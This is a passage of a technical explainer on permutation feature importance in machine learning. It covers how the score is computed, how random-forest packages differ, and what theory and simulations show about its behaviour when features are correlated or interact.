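# Permutation feature importance: where it misleads, and what happens when a model is retrained on its top-ranked features

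## How permutation importance is computed

Permutation feature importance measures how much a trained prediction model depends on each of its inputs. An analyst shuffles the values in one input column, so that they no longer match their original rows, and records how much worse the predictions become. The more the error increases, the more of its accuracy the model was getting from that column. The method is a common way to explain models too complicated to read directly. Many analysts also use the resulting ranking to choose features, keeping only the highest-ranked columns and training a smaller model on them. Both uses can mislead when columns carry overlapping information, as they often do in real data.

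### Models, loss and random forests

A supervised model predicts an outcome from known facts, such as a flat's rent from its size. A computer fits the model to cases where the outcome is already known. In the data table, each row is a case and each column of facts is a feature. A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty. For numerical outcomes, the penalty is often the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. For categories, it may be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The model's error on a set of rows is its average loss over those rows. Because a flexible model can memorize the rows it trained on, analysts keep some rows back as test data and measure the error there.

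Much of the literature on permutation importance concerns random forests. A random forest consists of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no splits ("more than two rooms?") to sort rows into small groups, and it predicts the average outcome, or the most common category, of the training rows in each group. Each tree is grown on a different random draw of the rows, with only a random handful of features available at each split. The forest's prediction is the average of the trees' predictions, or their majority vote. When a tree's draw consists of n rows picked with replacement from a table of n, each row has a (1 − 1/n)ⁿ chance of being left out, which is about 37% unless the table is very small. The rows left out are that tree's out-of-bag data, and they serve as a test set for the tree without setting aside other data.

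### The algorithm, and an example by hand

Leo Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), introduced the shuffling score along with forests themselves. The general version, which scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* sets out for users of that Python library, needs only a trained model and a table of rows with known outcomes:

1. Compute the model's error *e* on the table.
2. Shuffle the values in column *j*, leaving the other columns and the outcomes where they are.
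3. Run the same model on the altered table and compute its new error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles, *K* times in all, and average the new errors.
5. Subtract *e*. Then restore the column and go on to the next feature.

Writing $e_{k,j}$ for the error after the *k*-th shuffle of column *j*, the importance of the feature is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_{k,j} \; - \; e .$$

Packages that work with a score such as accuracy, where higher is better, subtract the other way round. The quantity that this average estimates is a difference between two expected losses. In the notation of Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, which presents an R package for importance methods, it is

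$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big],$$

where $\hat f$ is the trained model, $L$ the loss, $Y$ the outcome, $X_{-j}$ all the features except *j*, and $\tilde X_j$ the shuffled feature. The same $\hat f$ stands in both terms: nobody retrains anything.

Suppose a trained model predicts the monthly rent of six invented flats, in hundreds of euros, as 2 + 2 × rooms + balcony, where balcony is 1 if the flat has one and 0 if it doesn't. The table also has a column for floor area, which the model does not use.

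| Flat | Rooms | Balcony | Area (m²) | Rent | Prediction | Squared error | Rooms, shuffled | New prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 70 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 70 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 16 |

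The original squared errors add up to 3, so the mean error is 0.5. After the shuffle they add up to 39, for a mean of 6.5, so the importance of rooms is 6.0 for this shuffle. Another shuffle, with the room counts in the order 3, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, gives a mean error of 3.83 and an importance of 3.33. The average over every possible shuffle is exactly 4.0. For the balcony column, the order 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 gives a mean error of 1.17 and an importance of 0.67. Floor area has an importance of zero under any shuffle, because shuffling it never changes the predictions.

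With the room counts shuffled, the model's error averages 4.5, whereas predicting the mean rent for all six flats would give an error of only 2.2. The error is higher because shuffling replaces the true room counts with false ones, which the formula still multiplies by two. For this reason, importance scores are not shares of a total. In scikit-learn's demonstration, a linear model of diabetes progression explains 0.356 of the variance on held-out data, but its top four features have importances of 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056 on the same scale, which add up to 0.524.

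### Choices that change the number

The score depends on whether the analyst shuffles training rows or held-out rows, and scikit-learn allows either. If a model has memorized individual training cases by their ID numbers, shuffling the IDs in the training data ruins its predictions, so the ID looks important. On new rows, the IDs don't help the model predict, so the score should be near zero. Held-out rows show which features contribute to accuracy on new cases, and a feature that matters only on the training rows may be a cause of overfitting.

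Chance also affects the result, especially in small tables. The reference page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.inspection.permutation_importance* gives an example with six rows, a perfect classifier, and one useful column made up of three ones and three zeros. A random shuffle puts the right value back in any given row half the time, so the true average fall in accuracy is 0.5. Ten shuffles gave an average of 0.467, with a standard deviation of 0.221 between shuffles. The function shuffles each column five times by default. More shuffles reduce the noise in the average, but the variation between shuffles doesn't measure how the score would change if the model had trained on a different sample. Measuring that requires refitting the model on resampled data, as Burk and colleagues explain.

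Some researchers prefer a ratio to a difference. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after scrambling by the error before it and call the result model reliance. A value of 2 means that the loss doubles, and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. Values below 1 are possible, for instance when a model treats a feature as rising with the outcome but the two move in opposite directions. Breiman's original output, the percent increase in misclassification, is this ratio minus 1, expressed as a percentage. Using a ratio instead of a difference does not change the ranking of features within one model, because every feature has the same denominator. It can matter a good deal when comparing models. An error that goes from 0.5 to 1.0 and one that goes from 5.0 to 5.5 both rise by 0.5, but the ratios are 2 and 1.1.

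The loss function has a subtler effect. For the two shuffles of the flats worked out above, squared error makes rooms nine times as important as the balcony (6.0 against 0.67), while absolute error makes it five times as important (1.67 against 0.33), because squaring gives large errors more weight. In the diabetes demonstration, the order of the features is the same under all three metrics, but the importance of sex is above the guide's threshold of two standard deviations above zero under two of them and below it under mean absolute percentage error. The scikit-learn developers warn of larger disagreements in classification when one class is rare. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the documentation for a commercial forest program, Breiman and Adele Cutler dropped misclassification as the loss in 2003 because it was too volatile when there are many features. They recommended the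 margin instead, which is the probability the forest assigns to the true class minus the highest probability it assigns to any other.

Some software also divides the score by its spread. The R package randomForest, a port of Breiman and Cutler's Fortran code, records the rise in error for each tree, averages over the trees, and by default divides the average by a measure of how much the rises vary. Its manual, Breiman, Cutler and colleagues' *Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression*, gives the divisor as "standard deviation" in one place and "standard errors" in another. The difference matters because a standard error is a standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trees, so with standard errors as the divisor, growing four times as many trees on the same data can roughly double every score. Strobl and Zeileis (2008) found that the power of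 the significance test Breiman and Cutler built on the score also rises with the number of trees, which is an arbitrary setting. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, object that a feature without influence has a spread close to zero, so dividing its tiny score by that spread can yield a large number. For these reasons, the undivided score seems safer to report.

### Three versions in random forest software

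For random forests, the score is called mean decrease accuracy (MDA). Bénard and colleagues read the code of four popular packages and found three different calculations under that name.

The train-test version is the general algorithm applied to a forest: train on some rows, then shuffle and measure the whole forest's error on others. It needs a separate test set, and the price is a smaller training set. Both of the remaining versions avoid that price by using out-of-bag rows. In the Breiman-Cutler version, each tree predicts its own out-of-bag rows before and after a shuffle, and the rises in error are averaged over the *M* trees:

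$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_\ell}\sum_{i \in \mathrm{OOB}_\ell}\Big[(y_i - T_\ell(\tilde x_i))^2 - (y_i - T_\ell(x_i))^2\Big],$$

where $T_\ell$ is a tree, $N_\ell$ the number of its out-of-bag rows, and $\tilde x_i$ row *i* with the feature shuffled. The Ishwaran-Kogalur version reverses the order of averaging and measuring. For each row it first averages the predictions of all the trees that did not train on it, which gives $\bar T_i$, and only then takes the error:

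$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(y_i - \bar T_i(\tilde x_i))^2 - (y_i - \bar T_i(x_i))^2\Big].$$

An example with two trees and one row shows why the order matters. Let the true outcome be 10 and the trees' predictions 8 and 12. Each tree has a squared error of 4, but their average prediction is 10, so its error is 0. Suppose shuffling a feature changes the first prediction from 8 to 6. The trees' mean error rises from 4 to 10, while the error of their average prediction rises only from 0 to 1. Bénard and colleagues regard the forest's error as the more natural measure, because averaging lets the trees' mistakes cancel and people use the averaged forest. They also prove that the three versions converge to different quantities as the data grow, although practitioners use them interchangeably.

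They attribute the per-tree calculation to Breiman's 2001 paper, though they note that it contains no formula for it. The paper's wording instead suggests an error calculated for the whole forest. Breiman shuffles the out-of-bag rows tree by tree, but waits until the end of the run to combine the resulting class predictions into one vote per row and compare that vote with the true class. The SAS documentation gives the same interpretation and adds that later authors generally compute the score per tree and average. The "original" MDA in most software is therefore a later revision.

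The packages have also moved since Bénard and colleagues examined them. The table gives their behavior according to the current manuals.

| Package | Whose error | Which rows | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn (Python) | The whole model | Any table the analyst supplies | Five shuffles; plain difference in score |
| randomForest (R) | Each tree | Out-of-bag | One shuffle per tree; divides by the spread across trees |
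| ranger (R) | Each tree | Out-of-bag | No importance unless requested; no division |
| randomForestSRC (R) | Blocks of ten trees | Out-of-bag or test | No importance unless requested; then a substitute for shuffling |

*A Fast Implementation of Random Forests* (Wright, 2024) lists division by the standard error as an option in ranger that is off by default, so two R users with the same data and the same kind of forest can get scores on different scales. The largest change is in randomForestSRC, where the maintainers, Ishwaran and Kogalur, have replaced permutation as the default with a faster method called "anti", which sends a row down the wrong branch wherever a tree splits on the feature. They caution that "anti" may be less accurate when classes are highly imbalanced, and a user who wants Breiman and Cutler's score must now select "permute". The package's block size setting allows a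 compromise between the two out-of-bag versions. Blocks of one tree reproduce the per-tree calculation, and larger blocks move the calculation toward the forest's error. Because of these differences, a paper that reports "MDA" without naming the package and its settings doesn't fully define the score.

### Why the method spread

Permutation importance is widely used largely because it takes little computation. With *p* features and *K* repeats, the general algorithm needs *pK* + 1 rounds of prediction and no further training, whereas measuring importance by removing each feature in turn means training *p* new models. Breiman got his scores from a single run of 1,000 trees, without a test set. He devised the method for forests, but it works with any model that returns predictions, including a neural network or a written formula. Loh, a statistician at Wisconsin, describes the scheme as widely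 copied, and Bénard and colleagues estimated that each of their four packages had around half a million users in 2020.

Permutation importance also had a weak alternative in impurity-based importance, the other score that forest packages commonly offer. That score adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the mixture of outcomes within a tree's groups, then averages the total over the trees, using only training data. It favors features with many distinct values and can assign importance to useless ones. In the *rfVarImpOOB vignette*, it ranks a meaningless passenger ID third of four features in a forest trained on Titanic passengers.

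### Two questions behind one score

A person reading a list of importances may want to know which columns a fitted model relies on for its accuracy. Someone auditing a credit score wants to know this, as does someone deciding which measurements a hospital must take with care because a model in use there depends on them. Other readers may want to know how much information a column carries about the outcome, regardless of which model was trained. For example, a geneticist looking for genes linked to a disease has little interest in the model itself.

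In the flats example, floor area scored zero, even though area is always 20 × rooms + 10 in that table and so carries the same information about rent as the number of rooms. Rewriting the model as 1 + area/10 + balcony leaves all six predictions unchanged, but gives area an importance of 4.0 and rooms an importance of zero. Both sets of scores describe their models correctly, but neither shows whether area matters for rent.

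Permutation importance measures how much a particular model relies on a feature, rather than how much the feature matters for predicting the outcome in general, because it holds the model fixed. Fisher and colleagues chose the term "model reliance" over "importance" to keep this clear, and the scikit-learn developers warn that a feature of low importance to a bad model could be very important to a good one. Between these two targets, Burk and colleagues place the learning algorithm, or how much models of a given type rely on a feature when they are trained on fresh samples of the same size. Measuring importance for the outcome itself would require the best possible prediction rule. Nobody has that rule, so the analyst must use the strongest model available, and even that is not enough when features overlap.

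Breiman's first example showed that a feature's permutation ranking can differ from its value when a model is retrained. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, shuffling ranked variable 2 far ahead, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. He then trained new forests on these features. Variable 2 alone gave a test error of 29.7%, compared with 23.1% for all eight features. Adding variable 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that a forest picks two identical features about equally often as it grows, so shuffling either one does the same damage, even though a model that has one gains nothing from the other. Similarly, the forest used variable 8, but that variable held very little information that variable 2 lacked. In a second example, on congressional voting records, the ranking and the retraining agreed. Shuffling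 one of the sixteen votes tripled the error in telling Republicans from Democrats, and a forest trained on that vote alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all sixteen.

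## What theory says the score measures when features are correlated

Breiman's diabetes data alone can't show whether the gap between a feature's permutation score and its value in retraining was an accident of one forest. Theorists avoid this problem by replacing the trained model with the best possible prediction rule, which gives the true average outcome for every combination of feature values. If the score is still misleading with this rule, poor training can't be the reason.

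### The score in an additive model

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out the score for an additive model, in which each feature makes a separate contribution to the outcome:

$$Y = f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2) + \dots + f_p(X_p) + \varepsilon .$$

The contributions may be curved, but the effect of one feature can't depend on the value of another. The noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the features are, and the features may be correlated in any way. The permutation importance of feature *j* is then twice the variance of its own contribution:

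$$I_j = 2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(f_j(X_j)\big).$$

The proof takes a few lines. Let $f$ be the sum of the contributions, which is the best possible rule here, and let $\tilde X_j$ be the shuffled value, which behaves like a fresh draw from the same column. Before the shuffle, the prediction misses by $\varepsilon$. Afterwards it misses by $\varepsilon + D$, where $D = f(X) - f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j})$ is the change in the prediction. The rise in squared error is therefore

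$$I_j = \mathbb{E}[(\varepsilon + D)^2] - \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon D] + \mathbb{E}[D^2] = \mathbb{E}[D^2],$$

because the noise averages zero at any feature values. In $D$, every contribution except the *j*-th cancels, which leaves $f_j(X_j) - f_j(\tilde X_j)$. These are two independent draws from one distribution, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance.

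The factor of two explains why a shuffled model can do worse than no model. Replacing the feature's contribution with its average would add the variance of that contribution to the model's error. Shuffling adds the same amount again, because the shuffled values vary too.

For a linear model, the formula becomes $2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that this is exact for any least-squares fit, even if the real relationship is not linear, when the score is computed on the training rows and averaged over shuffles. It can fail if the coefficients don't come from least squares. In the flats example, the coefficient of rooms was 2 and the variance of the room count is 2/3, so the formula gives 5.33, but the true average over shuffles was 4.0. They differ because the invented rent formula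 overstates the effect of a room, which is 1.5 by least squares, so its errors are correlated with the room count. With the least-squares coefficient, the score is 2 × 1.5² × 2/3 = 3.0, as the formula predicts.

### Does correlation change the score?

The formula doesn't include the other features, so Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) conclude in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* that correlation leaves the score largely unaffected. But Gregorutti and colleagues, who proved the additive result, conclude that the score is strongly sensitive to correlation. Both conclusions are correct because the two groups hold different things fixed while they vary the correlation.

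When two features have variance 1, correlation $c$ and the same coefficient $\beta$, the covariance of either feature with the outcome is $t = \beta(1 + c)$. The feature's own effect contributes $\beta$, and its correlation with the other feature contributes $c\beta$. If $\beta$ stays fixed as $c$ rises, $t$ grows and the score stays at $2\beta^2$. If $t$ stays fixed instead, $\beta$ falls to $t/(1+c)$ and the score falls to $2t^2/(1+c)^2$.

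| Correlation | Coefficient fixed at 0.7: covariance with outcome | Score | Covariance fixed at 0.7: coefficient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Fixed coefficients suit the study of a process that works the same way everywhere but whose inputs are more correlated in some samples than in others. Fixed covariances suit a comparison of features that look equally predictive one at a time, such as genes with the same association with a disease. When the covariances are fixed, the two features together also explain less of the outcome's variance as their correlation rises. If the outcome has variance 1, they explain 98% of it at *c* = 0 and 52% at *c* = 0.9.

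In a fixed linear model, the score falls when two features are correlated because training has already divided the weight between them. Gregorutti and colleagues explain the fall by saying that when one feature is shuffled, the other still carries similar information. That can't be quite right for a fixed linear model, because the other feature's coefficient doesn't change after the shuffle and so can't make up for the loss.

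The same reasoning covers a group of *p* features that all have correlation *c* with each other and covariance *t* with the outcome. Each covariance is now $\beta(1 + (p-1)c)$. Solving for $\beta$ and putting it into the formula gives

$$I_j = 2\left(\frac{t}{1 - c + pc}\right)^2 .$$

With *t* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.5, each feature scores 0.44 in a group of two, 0.11 in a group of five and 0.03 in a group of ten. Gregorutti and colleagues compared the formula with scores from forests of 1,000 trees. Averaged over 100 simulated datasets, the scores followed the formula as the correlation varied and as the group grew to 62 features.

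A feature outside the group, independent of the rest and with covariance *s*, scores $2s^2$. It can therefore outrank features that have a stronger relationship with the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, two features have covariance 0.7 with the outcome and correlation 0.9 with each other, while four independent features have covariance 0.6. The formula gives 0.27 for each of the pair and 0.72 for each of the four. (These are covariances rather than correlations. The outcome needs a variance of about 2 here, since the six features together explain 1.96.)

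Negative correlation has the opposite effect when the features' covariances with the outcome stay fixed. Suppose two features each have a covariance of 0.3 with an outcome of variance 1. If they are independent, each scores 0.18. If their correlation is −0.8, each has a coefficient of 1.5 and scores 4.5, more than four times the variance of the outcome. The scores are this high because the outcome depends on the sum of two features that mostly offset each other, and shuffling one destroys the offset. A high score is partly justified, since the two features together explain 90% of the variance and either one alone explains 9%. But the squared error of the best model without one of them would be only 0.81 higher, less than a fifth of the score.

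### Three components of the score

A gap between the score and the loss from removing a feature is a general result, and Bénard and colleagues worked out what fills it. They did so with a quantity from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a system's inputs carries over to its output. The total Sobol index of a feature is the share of the outcome's variance that can no longer be explained once the feature is removed:

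$$ST_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

The numerator measures how much the ideal prediction still varies when all the other features are known. In a linear model with linear relationships among the features, this is the squared coefficient times the variance in the feature that the other features can't predict. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, prove that several other definitions lead to the same quantity. The numerator equals the rise in squared error when the best model without the feature replaces the best model with it, which leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) estimates by retraining without the feature. It also equals half of the conditional permutation importance, which replaces the feature's value with one drawn to fit the rest of the row. These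 two methods therefore differ only in how they estimate the same number, although writers on the subject often treat retraining and shuffling as answers to different questions.

Ordinary shuffling estimates something else. To see what, fix all the features in a row except the *j*-th. Let *A* be the ideal prediction with the row's real value of feature *j*, and *B* the prediction with a shuffled value. Once the other features are fixed, *A* and *B* are independent, and for any two independent quantities

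$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + (\mathbb{E}A - \mathbb{E}B)^2 .$$

Averaging over rows splits the permutation score into three parts:

$$I_j = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid X_{-j})]}_{\text{removal}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(B \mid X_{-j})]}_{\text{marginal}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[A \mid X_{-j}] - \mathbb{E}[B \mid X_{-j}])^2\big]}_{\text{shift}} .$$

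The removal term is the total Sobol index multiplied by the variance of the outcome. The marginal term is the same calculation with values from the whole column, including values that don't fit the row. It therefore stays large even for a feature that the others could replace. Bénard and colleagues call its normalized form the marginal total Sobol index. The shift term measures how far shuffling moves the average prediction for a row. It is zero when the features are independent and grows with their dependence, and Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for it.

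The paper proves that as the data grow, both the train-test and the Breiman-Cutler versions of MDA converge to the sum of all three terms. The Ishwaran-Kogalur version lacks the marginal term. Each tree has its own shuffle, so averaging the predictions of enough trees cancels out the random variation in the shuffled values and leaves only their mean effect. By the same reasoning, randomForestSRC's default blocks of ten trees should keep roughly a third of the marginal term, because only three or four trees in a block were trained without any given row.

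Suppose that $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$, where the two features are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Given $x_2$, the real value of $x_1$ has mean $0.9x_2$ and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A shuffled value has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever $x_2$ is. The components of the score for $x_1$ are therefore:

- removal: 0.19
- marginal: 1
- shift: the average of $(0.9x_2)^2$, or 0.81

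The terms add up to 2, which agrees with the additive formula. A model retrained without $x_1$ would lose only 0.19 in accuracy, since it could put a coefficient of 1.9 on $x_2$ and recover the rest. That loss is 5% of the 3.8 units of variance that the two features explain together. The Ishwaran-Kogalur version gives 0.19 + 0.81 = 1, which is half the previous total but still about five times the accuracy lost by removing $x_1$.

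For a general correlation *c*, the terms are 1 − *c*², 1 and *c*². Their sum is always 2, which is the fixed-coefficient result from before, so the score is the same for two unrelated features as for two near-copies. As *c* rises, the removal term falls and the shift term rises by the same amount. The score can therefore stay the same even when the model needs the feature much less.

Single-feature scores also don't show how much the two features matter together. Removing either feature alone raises the error by 0.19, but removing both raises it by 3.8. Shuffling them together, so that each pair of values stays intact, gives a score of 7.6, while their separate scores add up to 4. Hooker and Mentch point out that none of the single-feature scores they examine can recover the joint score. Some software, including randomForestSRC's *vimp.rfsrc*, computes a joint score directly.

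In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a perfect predictor under squared loss, the ordinary permutation score is twice a "total index" computed with freely shuffled values, and the conditional score is twice the classical total Sobol index. The result for the conditional score agrees with that of Reyero Lobo and colleagues. The result for ordinary shuffling is less informative than it looks, because that index is defined as half the average squared change in prediction between a real value and a shuffled one. The index therefore contains all three terms and shouldn't be confused with the marginal term.

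### When features interact

In an additive model, the removal and shift terms add up to the marginal term, so all versions of MDA rank the features in the same order, by the variance of their contributions. Bénard and colleagues consider this order reasonable for someone who wants to interpret every influential feature. When the model includes interactions, the versions no longer agree on the order.

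Their supplement works through a case where two correlated features matter only through their product, and only in half of the rows. With unit variances and correlation $\rho$, the removal term for either feature is $\tfrac12(1-\rho^2)$, the marginal term is $\tfrac12$ and the shift term is $\tfrac32\rho^2$. The score is their sum, $1+\rho^2$. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the loss from removing the feature falls from 0.5 to 0.095, while the score rises from 1 to 1.81. Above a correlation of about 0.71, the shift term exceeds the other two combined.

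The other half of the rows depends on the product of a second pair. If the two pairs have equal strength and the second is more strongly correlated, removing one of its features reduces accuracy less, because each is easier to replace. Yet its features have higher permutation scores than those of the first pair. An analyst who discards the lowest-scoring feature would therefore start with one from the less redundant pair, which loses more accuracy. More data would not correct this, because the error is in the values the scores converge to.

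### Should correlation lower a feature's importance?

Calling the removal term the right answer assumes that a feature's importance is what a model would lose without it. Several statisticians reject that definition for correlated features. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) calls it a serious flaw that the total Sobol index substantially underestimates the importance of a feature that is highly correlated with others, because the leftover variance is too small to reflect the feature's effect. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) find in simulations that most LOCO-type scores also understate the importance of correlated features, a problem known as correlation distortion. If two columns are identical, each has a total Sobol index of zero, even if the outcome depends on nothing else.

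Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether this counts as a distortion depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area give overlapping information about its price. Someone who wants to know what each measurement adds to the other should discount both for the overlap, but someone who wants to know which measurements are useful predictors should not. Bénard and colleagues similarly distinguish finding a small set of features that predicts well, which calls for dropping one of two near-duplicates, from finding every influential feature for experts to study, which calls for keeping both.

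This position seems more defensible, and it partly supports using the permutation score. For an additive model, the score is a clear measure of the size of a feature's contribution. It doesn't show which features the model can do without, which is what analysts need to know when they use it to discard features. When features interact as well as correlate, the shift term makes the score hard to defend for either purpose.

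Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the score can show whether a feature adds information beyond the rest. Some authors have argued that it cannot, because shuffling breaks a feature's link with the other features as well as with the outcome. Under standard assumptions about the noise, the score's target is zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. The best possible prediction rule does not depend on such a feature, so shuffling it changes no prediction. For example, if $y$ depends only on $x_1$, then $x_2$ has a target of zero even if its correlation with $x_1$ is 0.9.

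The result has exceptions. A feature that affects only the spread of the outcome, not its average, also gets zero under squared loss. The proof also excludes features that are exact functions of others, like floor area in the flats example. In practice, a trained model will usually put some weight on a useless feature that is correlated with a useful one. The useless feature's score goes to zero only if that weight fades as the data grow, and an analyst who sees a small positive score can't easily tell whether the weight has faded. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for the permutation score. An ordinary t-test gives too many false positives at high correlation, because the usual bell-curve approximation fails when the true score is zero.

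### What the theorems assume

The formulas describe an ideal prediction rule, and a forest's score approaches the values they give only under certain conditions. Bénard and colleagues assume that the trees are consistent, meaning that as a tree grows deeper, the true average outcome varies less and less within each group. This holds for additive models. It can fail when features interact, because a tree makes the split that helps most immediately and so may pass over a feature that is useful only in combination with others. Small changes to the splitting rule restore the guarantee. The proof also assumes that each tree is grown on a subsample drawn without replacement and that its groups get larger as the data grow. The standard forest that Gregorutti and colleagues describe instead draws with replacement and grows its trees fully.

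The more restrictive condition is that the features, after rescaling, must fill a cube in which every combination of values has some minimum chance of occurring. Strongly correlated features rarely come close to meeting it. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model with columns for sex and pregnancy, where shuffling a column means making predictions for pregnant men. The normally distributed features in the examples above also violate the condition, because they are unbounded and because, at a correlation of 0.9, almost no rows have a high value of one and a low value of the other. The arithmetic still holds for the ideal rule, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a forest's score will approach the ideal rule's score, since the forest's score now depends on how the fitted model extrapolates.

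Bénard and colleagues showed how large the gap can be by simulating the two-product example, in which $x_3$ decides which product counts. They set the correlation to 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.6 between $x_4$ and $x_5$, and gave the first product 1.5 times the weight of the second. The table gives the results for forests of 300 trees trained on 3,000 rows. The Breiman-Cutler score is divided by twice the variance of the outcome to put it on the same scale as the total Sobol index.

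| Features | Total Sobol index | Limit of the score | Average score in forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| $x_4$, $x_5$ | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 and 0.09 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The forests' scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ were less than half of what the theorem predicts. The forests also ranked $x_3$ first, whereas the limit puts it behind $x_1$ and $x_2$. The limit did correctly predict one mistake in the forests' ranking, which placed $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_4$ and $x_5$ even though removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ hurts performance less.

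The agreement is better in simpler settings. Bladen and colleagues compared their linear formulas with simulated data of 3 to 12 features and 20 to 2,000 rows. Least-squares models matched the formulas almost perfectly. Forests followed the same trends as correlation rose, but their permutation scores fell well short of the formula when the features were independent. Because every feature had the same coefficient, the simulations can't show whether forests rank correlated features correctly against others. The features' variances also grew with the correlation, which raised the permutation score even though the coefficients were fixed. Standardizing the features would have removed that effect.

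The theory is less settled for classification. Gregorutti and colleagues could not relate the score to correlation in that setting, and the limits that Bénard and colleagues proved are for regression. The relationship is hard to derive because shuffling raises the misclassification rate only when it changes a case's predicted class. A feature can change every predicted probability and still score close to zero if few cases lie near the boundary between predicted classes. Measuring the squared change in the log-odds instead would restore the simple formula of twice the variance, but Gregorutti and colleagues consider that measure less relevant to classification. They also found no simple expression for how it depends on correlation.

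## Simulations in which the right answer is known

The theorems describe an ideal prediction rule, but analysts apply the score to trained models, which only approximate that rule. To measure how far a model's scores are off, researchers need to know the correct scores, which they can't get from a real dataset because nobody knows the formula behind its outcomes. In a simulation, researchers write the formula themselves, generate rows from it, train a model on those rows and compare the model's scores with the role they gave each feature.

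### Why forests favor correlated features

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) uses a simulation design that several later studies have reused or adapted. The design has twelve normally distributed features, each with variance 1, and the outcome is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first four features have pairwise correlations of 0.9, while the other eight are independent. Features 5 to 8 have the same coefficients as features 1 to 4 apart from the sign, so every correlated feature has an independent counterpart of equal strength.

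| Features | Coefficient | In the correlated group | Correlation with the outcome | Permutation score of the true formula | Rise in error if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 5 | Yes | 0.82 | 50 | 3.3 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | Yes | 0.80 | 8 | 0.5 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | Yes | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_5$, $x_6$ | −5 | No | −0.36 | 50 | 25 |
| $x_7$ | −2 | No | −0.15 | 8 | 4 |
| $x_8$ to $x_{12}$ | 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

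The last two columns follow from the formulas for additive models and use competing definitions of the right answer. They differ in how $x_1$ compares with $x_5$, but $x_1$ is not above $x_5$ in either, and $x_4$ has zero importance in both.

The forests' scores matched neither column. Across 500 simulated datasets, the correlated features, including those with small or zero coefficients, scored much too high relative to their independent counterparts.

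Part of the cause is how trees grow. When a tree chooses its first split, it compares the available features one at a time. Judged alone, $x_4$ looks like an excellent predictor because it is positively correlated with $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. When several candidate features were available at each split, $x_3$ and $x_4$ appeared in first splits more often than $x_5$ and $x_6$, despite their smaller coefficients. Later splits depend on the earlier ones in the same branch, so $x_4$ adds little once the branch has split on $x_1$. When all splits were counted, most of the preference for $x_3$ and $x_4$ disappeared.

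Strobl and colleagues attribute the rest to shuffling. They treat the score as a test of whether the feature is independent of both the outcome and the other features, so dependence on the other features alone can raise it. But shuffling $x_4$ wouldn't change the predictions of the true formula, so the score of $x_4$ rises only because the trees have given it some weight. For $x_1$, whether shuffling misleads depends on what the score is meant to measure. A score of 50 is far too high as an estimate of the loss from removing $x_1$, which is 3.3, but it is exactly right as a measure of the coefficient.

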